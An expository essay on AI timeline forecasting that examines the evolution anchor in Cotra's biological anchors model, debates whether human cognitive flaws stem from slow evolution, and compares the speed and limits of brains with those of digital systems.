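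These requirements are for 2020 algorithms. To turn them into dates, Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the biggest economy's GDP. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two or three years until it reached a limit, which was 10^36 FLOP for the evolution anchor. Her combined forecast gave transformative AI about an 8% chance of arriving before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, the chance under the evolution anchor alone does not reach 50% until about 2090, and then it stays there.

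### Corrections to the count

Anyone rerunning evolution would have to simulate both the animals' brains and their surroundings, and Cotra's figure leaves out the computation for the surroundings. Sempere pointed out that a computer training AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, has to keep track of the board as well as run the network.

The size of the omission depends on how detailed the surroundings must be. One of Sempere's examples was the video game Minecraft, which needs hardware capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* that running this hardware for a billion years would add only about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. A global model of the atmosphere would add about 4 × 10^29. Both amounts are negligible next to the 10^41 FLOP for the brains. But one Minecraft world could hardly hold 10^21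 animals. If every animal needed its own copy, the total for the surroundings would rise to about 5 × 10^48 FLOP, 50 million times as much as for the brains.

*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* went much further, proposing to simulate every molecule because evolution changes neurons only indirectly, through DNA. It assumed 1 FLOP per second for each of the 10^28 atoms in a human body and a population of 10^10 people, then multiplied by a million to cover other organisms and the environment. Over 10^16 seconds, this comes to 10^60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt thought one operation per atom per second was far too few and the factor of a million was arbitrary.

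Shulman and Bostrom anticipated this kind of objection. They doubted that a faithful copy of nature would be the best place to evolve intelligence. Engineers could design a simpler world that rewards abstract reasoning more than fast instincts or sharp eyesight, and they could probably test a creature's abilities without simulating its whole life. This is a good reply to the demand for molecular detail, but it leaves open how simple the world could be. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to work that out and made little progress. They noticed that an answer would defeat the purpose of the anchor, since it would rest on speculation about what evolution might have needed instead of on what it used.

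The forecaster Ege Erdil avoided counting animals altogether. He treated the Earth as a computer with a limited supply of energy, about 4 × 10^24 joules a year from the Sun. Landauer's principle, a result in physics, sets a minimum amount of energy for erasing one bit of information. At 3 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature Erdil started from, the minimum is about 3 × 10^-23 joules, so the Earth's energy would pay for about 10^47 erasures a year. He then made four reductions, which Ahuja and Schmidt list in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

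- 2 to 3, because each FLOP probably took evolution 100 to 1,000 erasures;
- 4 to 5, because real physical systems are much less efficient than the theoretical limit;
- 2 to 3, because most of the energy had nothing to do with evolution;
- 2, because the Earth's surface is at about 300 degrees above absolute zero, not 3.

This left about 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years, 10,000 times Cotra's figure. Ahuja and Schmidt preferred to convert energy into computation at the rate a human brain or body achieves. This gave upper limits of 6 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^40 FLOP, slightly below Cotra's estimate. Their method still depends on a guess about how much computation a brain performs. It also doesn't answer the original objection that a computer may need more energy to simulate a natural process than the process itself used.

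Another correction accounts for luck. If intelligence evolves on very few planets, one run of evolution would probably fail, and counting only the run that succeeded understates the computation needed. Erdil put this correction at up to six orders of magnitude, which would raise Cotra's figure to as much as 10^47. He based it on Hanson's model, in which an expanding civilisation appears on only one planet in 10^20. The correction is much smaller than 10^20 because, as the AI researcher John Schulman had argued, a single long computation is far more useful than many short ones of the same total length. Erdil also gave a reason to make no correction at all. Hanson's model puts the last very unlikely step about 300 million years ago. If the abilities that matter for general intelligence appeared within the last 10 million years, luck played little part in the stage that engineers have to repeat.

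Evolution's wastefulness is a reason to lower the estimate of the computation needed. Natural selection was not directed at producing intelligence and often worked against it, because larger brains use more energy and take longer to mature. In dangerous surroundings, animals die before they can benefit from learning. Much selection went into contests between immune systems and parasites. The same lethal mutations kept occurring, and evolution could not use the results of one mutation to predict the effects of similar ones. Engineers could avoid much of this waste, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether doing so would reduce the computation needed by 5 orders of magnitude, 10, or 25.

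Subtracting 25 orders of magnitude from Cotra's figure leaves 10^16 FLOP, which a modern laptop can perform in a few hours and which is surely too little. Adding the computation needed to simulate molecules gives 10^60. With a range this wide, the count cannot show when advanced AI will arrive, though it might still indicate how much computation would be more than enough.

### Yudkowsky's objection

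Yudkowsky argued that we would learn very little even from a perfect count. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, his 2021 essay in the form of imaginary conversations, begins with a forecast Moravec made in 1988. Moravec had estimated from the retina that the brain performs about 10^13 operations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed around 2010, and human-level AI to arrive at the same time. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive.

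In Yudkowsky's analysis, the date advanced AI arrives depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec could plot the available computing power on a graph, but he knew almost nothing about how much was needed at each level of knowledge, which was enough to spoil his forecast.

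The evolution anchor has the same problem, because evolution and engineers use computation so differently that the amount one needed is a poor guide to the amount the other will need. Yudkowsky recalled seeing an estimate based on evolution in about 2006 and finding it absurdly large, although he hadn't foreseen that gradient descent would replace evolutionary search. He thought rerunning evolution appealed to people because they could do it without understanding minds. He expected anyone who did understand minds to need less computation than evolution used, and even less than a brain uses. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times per second, so a brain has to do many things at once, whereas a chip can do billions of steps one after another and finish some tasks with far less computation.

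Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrated the problem with a comparison that Ahuja and Schmidt retell. A Victorian scientist tries to predict when people will build spaceships by extending the trend in ship size until ships are as big as the moon. The trend may be real, but the scientist has missed the need for rockets.

Cotra's defenders, including Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, replied that she was setting a rough upper limit. They argued that by the time anyone can afford the brute-force method, somebody will probably have used it or found a cheaper one, so it doesn't matter if engineers work differently from evolution. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Karnofsky called her method the best available way to estimate a date, but admitted that its complexity and short history made it less trustworthy than other kinds of forecast. Yudkowsky answered that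 such a limit holds only if the brute-force method works at all. He suspected that the exact design behind GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would stop improving not far beyond that model's level, however much computation it received.

Another reply, made by Carl Shulman among others, is that progress in AI software has depended mostly on hardware, because researchers find good algorithms fairly soon after they have computers fast enough to run them. If so, new ideas do not hold up progress for long, and a forecaster can learn a good deal from computing power alone. This supports Cotra's general approach better than it supports the evolution anchor, because it gives a reason to measure computation but no reason to think that the amount natural selection used indicates how much engineers need.

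### How the forecast has fared

The largest known training run, for xAI's language model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Companies rarely publish such figures for their newest models, so there may have been larger runs. The evolution anchor, at 10^41 FLOP, is 200 trillion times larger than the Grok 4 run. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate developers would need another 20 years to reach the anchor. They could not afford to do so, because even if the price of computation kept halving at the rate Cotra assumed, their spending would have to increase several hundred billion times.

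AI systems do research mathematics and professional programming with far less than 10^41 FLOP, so evolution's total was a very poor estimate of what these abilities require. The systems needed less partly because they learned from human writing. This doesn't refute the anchor as an upper limit, since its defenders expected people to find a way to use less computation. But people who took it as the likely requirement would have expected far slower progress than actually occurred.

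Cotra's forecast as a whole did better. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Alexander credits her with foreseeing that AI would improve mainly through more computation, and with predicting quite accurately how much companies would spend and how fast prices would fall. Progress has also been smooth enough to measure in effective compute, which is computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Yudkowsky had expected a change of method that would make such measurements useless, but Alexander thinks nothing so drastic has happened. However, he thinks Cotra's date in the 2050s is no longer plausible, and says most current estimates are between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

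He mainly blames Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would make computation about 30% more productive each year, when the actual improvement was about 200%. Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. The medium-horizon anchor, which Cotra weighted most heavily, was roughly 12 orders of magnitude above the approximately 10^23 FLOP used to train GPT-3. Effective compute would take about 22 years to grow that much at the expected rate and 12 at the actual rate.

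Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a well-known program from 2012, had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can work directly on a narrow test like that one but had no such test for transformative AI. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simplest gains. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this part of the forecast than on any other.

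Alexander finds the outcome encouraging, because correcting a few inputs gives a sensible answer. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a new version of the model that allowed for AI speeding up its own development, and its central date was 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's more recent figures into Davidson's model in 2025, the date moved to 2030. A sceptic could instead conclude that a model with so many uncertain inputs can produce almost any date. Yudkowsky made a similar complaint in 2021. He noted that Cotra's median was 30 years away, as every forecast of human-level AI is according to an old joke, and suspected that the adjustable inputs had helped produce that figure. AI has not yet transformed the world economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, so it is too early to say which side is right.

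The evolution anchor had little to do with the successes or the error. Alexander says the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the forecast. (The 10^45 FLOP he gives for the evolution anchor is Erdil's figure, not Cotra's.) The lifetime anchor, which had the lowest weight of the six, is now the closest to actual training runs. Even if five years of better algorithms made Grok 4's computation 250 times as productive as it would have been in 2020, the run would be equivalent to only about 10^29 FLOP at 2020 standards, which is ten times the lifetime anchor and a trillionth of the evolution anchor.

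Alexander's reader David Schneider-Joseph noticed a deeper problem, which Alexander shared in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had assumed that AI would be roughly 300 times less efficient than the brain, based partly on how other machines compare with nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, whatever AI researchers had discovered by then, and so would counting nematodes.

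## Are human mental flaws the result of slow evolution?

The amount of computation that evolution used has been a poor guide to how much AI needs. Forecasters also reason from the quality of the human minds that evolution produced. People forget most of what they read, lose their place in long calculations and misjudge probabilities. If these flaws exist because evolution is slow and began shaping human minds only recently, engineers, who work much faster, should be able to build minds without them.

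### The "stupidest possible" species

Bostrom suggested that we may be the "stupidest possible" technological species. He added that we are not especially well adapted to this niche and filled it because we got there first.

The reasoning behind this remark is roughly that a species needs some minimum of mental ability before it can develop technology. Ability rises slowly over millions of years, but once a lineage reaches the minimum, technology develops so quickly that the species has no time to evolve much further. Writing is about 5,000 years old, so only about 200 generations separate the first scribes from the first computers. So when members of the species begin to wonder how clever they are, they are still close to the minimum.

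The argument's main strength is that it requires very little knowledge of brains. It would apply to any species, on any planet, whose ability rose slowly and whose technology followed quickly. It also makes an upper limit near the human level look unlikely, since it would be a strange coincidence if the minimum ability needed to start a civilisation were also the maximum possible.

Blaming our flaws on slow evolution implies that natural selection would have removed our forgetfulness and biases if it had had more time. We can check this with some arithmetic.

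### How much selection can do in 400 generations

At 25 years per generation, about 240,000 generations have passed since our ancestors separated from the ancestors of chimpanzees 6 million years ago. About 12,000 have passed since the first *Homo sapiens*, some 300,000 years ago, and about 400 since farming began.

Four hundred generations may seem very few. Whether they are depends on how far selection can shift a trait in a single generation, which breeders predict with a formula called the breeder's equation:

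R = h²S

S, the selection differential, is the average trait value of the individuals who reproduce minus the average of the whole population. R, the response, is how far the average moves in the next generation. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic effects that parents reliably pass on.

LibreTexts' *The Response to Phenotypic Selection* describes a field experiment in Illinois in which one line of corn averaged 4.78% oil in 1897. The breeders chose 24 individuals that averaged 5.2%, so the selection differential (S) was 0.42 percentage points. The offspring averaged 5.1%, so the response to selection (R) was 0.32 percentage points, and the heritability (R/S) was about 0.76.

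If S and the heritability stay constant, the average moves by n × h² × S over n generations. The table below applies this formula to a hypothetical trait with a heritability of 0.5. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals differ (for many traits, about two thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average). An S of 0.1 standard deviations means that someone one standard deviation above average leaves about 10% more offspring than the average person.

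| Extra offspring per standard deviation | Shift per generation | Shift in 400 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 standard deviations | 20 standard deviations |
| 2% | 0.01 standard deviations | 4 standard deviations |
| 0.5% | 0.0025 standard deviations | 1 standard deviation |

Even the middle row shows a large change. After a shift of four standard deviations, the average person would be at a level that only about one person in 30,000 had reached before.

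The formula becomes less reliable over many generations, because heritability can fall as a population uses up its genetic variation. But selection can keep producing change for more than a century. The Illinois breeders raised the average oil content from 4.7% in 1896 to 22.1% in 2004, at a nearly constant rate.

Weak natural selection can also produce large changes. Red deer trapped on the island of Jersey shrank from about 200 kg to 36 kg within 6,000 years, or some 1,200 deer generations, an average of about 0.14 kg per generation. With a heritability of 0.5, the deer that reproduced needed to be, on average, only about 0.27 kg lighter than the population as a whole.

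Human brains evolved much more slowly than selection would have allowed. Our ancestors' brains grew from roughly 450 to 1,350 cubic centimetres over about 3 million years. The standard deviation among people today is around 130 cubic centimetres, so brains grew by about seven standard deviations in 120,000 generations. Selection as strong as in the top row of the table would have produced the same growth in 140 generations. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, report a selection differential for human brain weight of only 0.0004 per generation during the Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago. They conclude that trade-offs limited brain size even while it was growing quickly by evolutionary standards.

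Lack of time is therefore not enough to explain our flaws. If people with better memory or judgement had consistently had more surviving children, and no other selection had opposed these abilities, a few hundred generations would have been enough for a large improvement. Selection for these abilities must have been weak, inconsistent or opposed by selection for something else. Inconsistent selection is common in the wild. For example, selection on a species of finch on one of the Galápagos islands reversed direction a number of times over several decades of measurements.

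Evolution is slow in another way, however. The breeder's equation describes what happens when selection acts on genetic differences that a population already has. Some improvements need a new mutation, which starts with a single carrier. If the mutation gives an advantage of s, the ratio of its copies to the alternatives grows by a factor of about 1 + s per generation. For the mutation to go from 0.01% of the population to 50%, this ratio must rise from 1:9,999 to 1:1, which takes about

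ln(9,999)/s ≈ 9.2/s generations.

Bostrom and Sandberg report that a mutation with a 0.1% advantage takes 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread. With a 10% advantage, it takes only 92 generations, or 2,300 years. A mutation with a 1% advantage would need 920 generations, or 23,000 years, which is more than twice the time since farming began.

More time may not help evolution if every small step towards an improvement makes things worse. Bostrom and Sandberg's example is the appendix. Our ancestors would probably have been healthier without one, but a smaller appendix becomes infected more easily, so selection could not remove it gradually. Engineers can avoid this problem by planning several changes at once.

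Slow evolution is a better explanation for a bad design than for a bad setting. Memory and reasoning seem to depend at least partly on settings, since people already differ in both and some of the differences are genetic.

### What ancient DNA shows

Bostrom's argument assumes that genes have hardly changed since technology began. Geneticists can now test this with DNA from old skeletons.

*Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the last 18,000 years. Migration and selection both change how common a genetic variant is. To separate the two, the researchers accounted for how these people were related, then tested whether the date at which someone lived still helped predict which variants they carried. They found 479 places in the genome where selection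 had almost certainly made a variant consistently more or less common. No earlier study of this kind had found more than 21.

The result supports earlier work by the anthropologist John Hawks. In *How human evolution has been speeding up*, he recalls that he and his colleagues concluded in 2007, from the DNA of living people, that human evolution had accelerated in the last 40,000 years. People had moved into new regions and taken up farming, so different traits became useful. The population had also grown more than a hundredfold, which produced proportionally more mutations. But many of the best-understood changes affect immunity, diet and skin colour.

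The evidence on mental abilities is harder to interpret. Akbari and colleagues used polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants associated with a trait in people today. The score for intelligence test performance rose by 0.74 standard deviations over 10,000 years, with a standard error of 0.12, and the score for years of schooling rose by 0.63. Most of the increase happened more than 2,000 years ago. The score for brain volume did not change detectably.

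If the score for intelligence tests had risen because people became more intelligent by the same amount, their intelligence would have risen by about 0.002 standard deviations per generation, slightly slower than the rate in the bottom row of the table. This assumes 29 years per generation, the figure Akbari and colleagues use.

There are good reasons to doubt that the score measures any such thing:

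- A variant in the score is often just a marker located near the one that has the effect. Hawks points out that the two may not have occurred together in ancient populations as they do in modern ones.
- Differences in ancestry can create false results. The Infinitesimal's *How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings* describes a simulation in which two populations differ in a trait only because of their environments. The resulting score predicts differences between individuals correctly but also shows large genetic differences between the populations, which do not exist.
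- The scores come from modern societies. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Complex Traits in European Populations of Modern Humans* warns that genetic studies of intelligence measure performance in a Western education system. Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna (2021), in *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability*, argue more generally that a gene's effect on behaviour depends on the culture around it, so an effect found in one society may be absent or even reversed in another.

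To deal with the problem of ancestry, Akbari and colleagues repeated the analysis of schooling with genetic effects measured in East Asia, where patterns of ancestry are unrelated to those in ancient Europe. They still found the rise. They also found it, though only weakly, when they used effects measured by comparing members of the same family.

It is unclear which traits selection favoured. For most of the period, nobody could have taken an intelligence test or gone to school. Many of the variants linked to test scores and schooling are also linked to a lower risk of diabetes, so selection may have acted on metabolism instead. In Iceland, the genetic score for schooling fell over the last century. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* reports a rise in a genetic score for general cognition among 3,244 ancient West Eurasians, but no change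 in a score based on variants linked to language.

This doesn't weaken Bostrom's argument much, because even on the largest estimate of the change, people today are within about one standard deviation of the first farmers. But the DNA evidence does contradict the idea that evolution was too slow to do anything in ten thousand years.

### Why selection leaves flaws in place

Bostrom and Sandberg discuss drugs and genetic changes that might improve people. They ask of any proposed improvement why we have not already evolved it. If nobody can answer, the improvement probably has a hidden drawback. They sort the good answers into three groups: changed trade-offs, differences between what evolution favoured and what we value, and limits on what evolution can produce.

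The same question is useful for AI, because the reason for a human flaw affects whether machines will share it. With one addition, that some problems are hard for any mind, Bostrom and Sandberg's answers suggest four possible explanations:

- **Too little time.** Selection has not yet corrected the flaw, or could not reach the correction by small steps.
- **Reproduction, not truth.** Selection favoured whatever led to more descendants, and accurate beliefs only when they helped with that.
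- **Trade-offs.** Correcting the flaw would have used energy, time or brain tissue that was more valuable elsewhere.
- **Difficulty of the problem.** Any mind with the same information would make the same mistakes.

The trade-offs are easiest to see in the body. The brain is 2% of our weight but uses about 20% of our energy, and about 60% in newborns. A baby's head also has to fit through a birth canal that is narrow because we walk upright. These constraints were serious for hunter-gatherers, but plentiful food and caesarean sections have since eased them. They don't apply to an AI system, whose size isn't limited by birth and which can use far more energy than a human body can.

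Other trade-offs come from the nature of thinking. More concentration seems like an obvious improvement, but someone who concentrates too long on one thing neglects others. Suppose that working on a task for t seconds earns a reward of 1 − e^(−0.6t), which rises quickly at first and then levels off, and that switching to a new task takes 5 seconds. The average reward per second is

(1 − e^(−0.6t)) / (t + 5)

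This is highest at about 2.9 seconds per task. Someone who stays for 10 seconds earns over a third less. A drug that increased this person's concentration would make them worse off.

Real stimulants show a similar pattern. Drugs such as modafinil and amphetamines tend to help people who perform poorly without them, but often do little for people who already perform well, or even make them perform worse. Memory also has an optimal level. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria described a man, Solomon Shereshevsky, whose memory seemed to have no limit. Shereshevsky complained that he was bad at recognising faces because he noticed how much they changed from one moment to the next.

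AI developers cannot avoid trade-offs of this second kind just by working faster than evolution. A software agent also has to decide when to abandon an approach that isn't working. But the best balance depends on how much is lost by persisting or switching, and if a machine can switch tasks instantly or run many copies of itself, its best balance will be different from ours.

### Four explanations of anchoring

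Anchoring is a good test case because psychologists have studied it thoroughly. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of United Nations countries that were African. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. The number on the wheel was obviously irrelevant, but it influenced people's answers.

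Lack of time could partly explain why this flaw in estimating percentages persists. Hardly anyone had to make such estimates until a few generations ago, so selection has had no chance to improve how we make them. But lack of time doesn't explain why an untrained mind should make this error rather than another. If it were the whole explanation, engineers could remove the flaw by training an AI on many such questions and correcting its answers.

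People who move their estimates towards numbers that others suggest may get along better with them, and this could have mattered more for our ancestors' reproduction than being right. If so, an AI would anchor when its training rewarded agreement, for example because human raters preferred answers close to their own, but not when its training rewarded only accuracy. This account might explain why people anchor on another person's opinion, but it is less convincing for a number from a wheel of fortune, where agreement has no social benefit.

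The trade-off explanation has the most developed theory. The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths are leading advocates of resource rationality, the view that many human errors result from making the best use of limited time and computation. On this view, a person making an estimate starts from an initial value, the anchor, and adjusts it step by step, stopping when another step would improve accuracy too little to justify the extra time and computation.

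A made-up example shows how this produces a bias. Suppose that the anchor is 40 points from the right answer, that each step of adjustment removes a quarter of the remaining error, and that a step is worth the effort only if it removes at least 2 points. The error falls from 40 to 30, then 22.5, 16.9, 12.7, 9.5 and 7.1. The next step would remove only 1.8 points, so the person stops, with an answer that is still 7.1 points off in the direction of the anchor. If each step took a hundredth of the effort, it would be worth taking 22 steps, and the final error would be less than 0.1 points.

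Lieder, Griffiths and two colleagues tested this idea in 2018 with estimation tasks that varied the penalties for time and error separately. People adjusted less when the penalty for time was high and more when the penalty for error was high, as the theory predicts. But Tversky and Kahneman had found that paying people for accuracy did not reduce anchoring. Critics also object that the theory is too flexible, since researchers who can choose how heavily to weigh time and error can make almost any mistake look optimal. If the theory is right about anchoring, the bias should shrink in machines as computation becomes cheaper.

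Part of anchoring may not be a flaw at all. The numbers that people encounter usually contain some information. A house's asking price, for instance, says something about its value. Suppose that your own guess is typically wrong by 20 units and the suggested number by 40, and that the two errors are independent. The most accurate estimate gives the suggestion a weight of

20² / (20² + 40²) = 0.2

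so you should move a fifth of the way towards it. An AI that refused to do this would be less accurate, however much computing power it had. The wheel of fortune is different because it contains no information, so the right weight is zero.

The most plausible account combines the last two explanations. People have a sensible habit of using nearby numbers, but they do so even when those numbers are irrelevant, and they stop adjusting too early because thinking takes effort. Slow evolution plays only a small part, and faster engineering would not necessarily remove the bias.

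### How language models acquire human biases

Language models can acquire a bias by learning from people who have it, which none of the four explanations covers. Pretraining rewards a model for matching what people wrote, whether or not they were right.

In 2025 Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues further trained a language model from Meta on the results of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people had made over 10 million choices. The new model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing psychological theories did. Centaur learned its habits of choice from records of what people did, without any role for natural selection.

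Ordinary models also show human biases without anyone intending it. Jiaxu Lou and Yifan Sun found in 2024 that numerical hints shifted the answers of models such as GPT-4, a bias known as anchoring. Telling the models to reason step by step or to ignore the hint was not enough to remove the bias. This is some evidence that a shortage of computation does not cause the models' anchoring, because reasoning step by step uses more computation. The models may instead have learned from human text that answers tend to be close to numbers mentioned earlier.

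A model could acquire a bias during pretraining or during the later training that turns it into a useful assistant. Itay Itzhak, Yonatan Belinkov and Gabriel Stanovsky tried to separate these stages in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025). They trained models several times with different random starting conditions, swapped the later training data between models, and measured more than 30 biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared only the later training data, so pretraining seems to be the main source.

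The later stage of training, which turns a model into a chatbot, can matter more for some biases. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Lieder compared several language models with people. In their first study, 285 Americans and the models answered 22 dilemmas. People often judge harm caused by acting to be worse than the same harm caused by doing nothing, and the models showed this omission bias more strongly. In a second study, with 474 people, most of the models tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. The human participants did not share this bias. Both biases appeared again when 491 people and the models considered everyday dilemmas from Reddit. Cheung and her colleagues then compared models before and after the chatbot training and concluded that it was the likely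 cause.

These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and any one bias may be stronger or weaker in newer systems. The results still undermine the argument that machines will be free of human mental flaws because slow evolution caused those flaws. A much faster process than natural selection can produce some of the same flaws, because they are in the training data, and it can also produce new ones.

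Training without human data removes the copied flaws, at least where a computer can score the results. In 2017 DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero to play Go entirely through games against itself. It won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, which had learned partly from human games. But programs trained in this way have weaknesses of their own. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported training an opponent that beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any person, in more than 97% of games. The opponent's strategy would fail against a decent amateur.

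### How close are humans to the minimum?

Bostrom's remark about the stupidest possible species could still be true, even though slow evolution is a poor explanation for our flaws. It requires only that ability rose slowly, for whatever reason. If ability increased in step with brain size, at seven standard deviations in 3 million years, it would have risen by only 0.7 standard deviations in the 300,000 years since the first *Homo sapiens*. Even if the earliest members of our species were already clever enough for civilisation, we would be less than one standard deviation above them.

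The timing of technology is a more serious difficulty. If people had the necessary ability 300,000 years ago, they took about 290,000 years to start farming. If they acquired it much later, it is hard to explain why farming began independently in the Near East, China, New Guinea and the Americas, all within several thousand years of the end of the last ice age. The ancestors of these farmers had lived apart for much longer than that, so they are unlikely to have all evolved the ability at about the same time. A warmer and more stable climate, larger populations and gradually accumulated knowledge are more likely causes.

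If so, the minimum ability a species needs to develop technology depends on its circumstances, including its population size. Inventions often come from unusually able individuals, and larger populations have more such people. For a trait that follows a normal distribution, the highest member of a group of 10,000 is typically about 3.9 standard deviations above average, and the highest in a group of a million about 4.9. This hundredfold increase in population therefore raises the ability of the best individual about as much as raising everyone's ability by one standard deviation. A somewhat less intelligent species might have developed technology if it had been more numerous, and a more intelligent one might have failed to if it had lived in small, isolated groups.

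Intelligence is also not the only requirement for technology. Readers of *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us*, a blog post about how easily intelligence evolves, pointed out that dolphins have no limbs for making complex tools and that octopuses die after mating, so they cannot teach their young. The first technological species on a planet therefore need not be barely intelligent. In principle, a species without hands could become much cleverer than the minimum technology requires, and begin to develop technology only after it acquired them. This probably did not happen to our ancestors, who were making stone tools when their brains were still about the size of a chimpanzee's.

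More importantly for forecasting AI, the minimum intelligence needed for technology gives no information about the maximum possible. A species could be at the lowest level that allows technology and still be close to the highest level that brains can reach, if further improvement were very difficult. Differences among people are better evidence of room above the average. Some people have far better memories or far more mathematical ability than others, with brains that have the same basic design and use about the same amount of energy. Evolution has therefore not brought everyone to the limit of what a human brain can do. These differences suggest at least a few standard deviations of room within human biology, but they don't show how much further a machine could go.

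## From human limits to the potential of machines

A brain has to fit inside a skull, run on the energy in food and wait for slow electrochemical signals, and a computer does not. Many forecasters infer that machines could become much better thinkers than people. Their inference has three steps:

1. Human thought has certain limits.
2. These limits come from biology.
3. A machine without them will be far more capable.

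Human thought has limits, but biology may not cause all of them. Some may apply to any mind that has to act in the physical world. And removing a limit makes a system more capable only if that limit was holding it back.

### The limits in numbers

The best-known figures are Bostrom's for the speed of neurons and microchips, which AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence about the future of AI, quotes in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. The table adds the other limits that forecasters usually mention.

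| Limit | Human brain | Digital system |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the parts | Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second | Processors tick about 2 billion times a second |
| Speed of signals | Up to about 120 metres a second | About 200 million metres a second in optical fibre |
| Power | About 20 watts | 700 watts for one Nvidia H100 chip, a billion for a very large data centre |
| Size | About 1,350 cubic centimetres | As large as a building, or several |
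| Working memory | About four items | The text of several books |
| Time to learn | Less than a million hours | Many copies can learn at once |
| Link to other minds | Speech, at about 39 bits a second | Networks, at billions of bits a second |

Slow signals restrict how large a brain can usefully be. If a signal must travel from one part of a system to another and back within a hundredth of a second, the parts can be at most 60 centimetres apart if connected by nerves, but 1,000 kilometres apart if connected by optical fibre. The birth canal limits the size of human heads more tightly than signal speed does.

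Human working memory is so limited that multiplying two three-digit numbers without paper takes most people's full concentration. Yudkowsky's essay *My Childhood Role Model* treats this as a sign of how poorly the brain suits such work, since the task is hard even with trillions of synapses firing.

The most surprising figure is for human behaviour as a whole. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated that people perceive, remember and act at only about 10 bits per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A fast typist writes two words a second, with about five characters per word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives

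2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second.

Other tasks give similar results. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds picked out one of about 2^226 possible orders, at 18 bits per second. By contrast, the 6 million colour-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, so hardly any of what we see affects what we do.

Zheng and Meister suggest an evolutionary explanation. The first nervous systems probably steered small sea animals towards food and away from predators. An animal is in only one place and can move in only one direction at a time, so it has only one such decision to make. Human thought may have inherited this arrangement, which would explain why even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another. Zheng and Meister expect machines to be free of this restriction, and imagine future roads designed for vehicles that process thousands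 of bits per second.

Their estimate counts only behaviour that changes the outcome of a task. Pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key harder does not, as *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains. In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but noted that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates.

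A rate in bits per second measures how fast someone makes choices, regardless of their quality. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so specifying one takes about 5 bits. A grandmaster who thinks for three minutes produces about 0.03 bits per second, while a careless beginner who moves after five seconds produces about 1. So a machine that makes a thousand times as many choices per second as a person is not necessarily a better thinker.

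### Ten million times faster

The speed ratio between chips and neurons comes from one division:

2,000,000,000 ÷ 200 = 10,000,000

A machine that thought exactly like a person but ten million times faster would get through a year of thought in about three seconds. But one tick of a processor's clock does far less than a thought, and less even than the firing of a neuron, which combines signals from a thousand or more other cells.

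Ege Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024) works out where all the ticks go. To produce one token, a large language model passes numbers through about 100 layers in turn, and each layer requires at least two matrix multiplications (calculations on large tables of numbers), one after the other. On the chips of the time, each multiplication took at least 100 microseconds if the chip was to work efficiently, so a token took about

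100 × 2 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds.

At 20 milliseconds per token, a model produces 50 tokens per second, which is not far from the speed at which people read. A chip's clock ticks about 28 million times in those 20 milliseconds to produce one word or part of one. Companies have since built chips that produce more than a thousand tokens per second with some models, but even these are nowhere near ten million times faster than a person.

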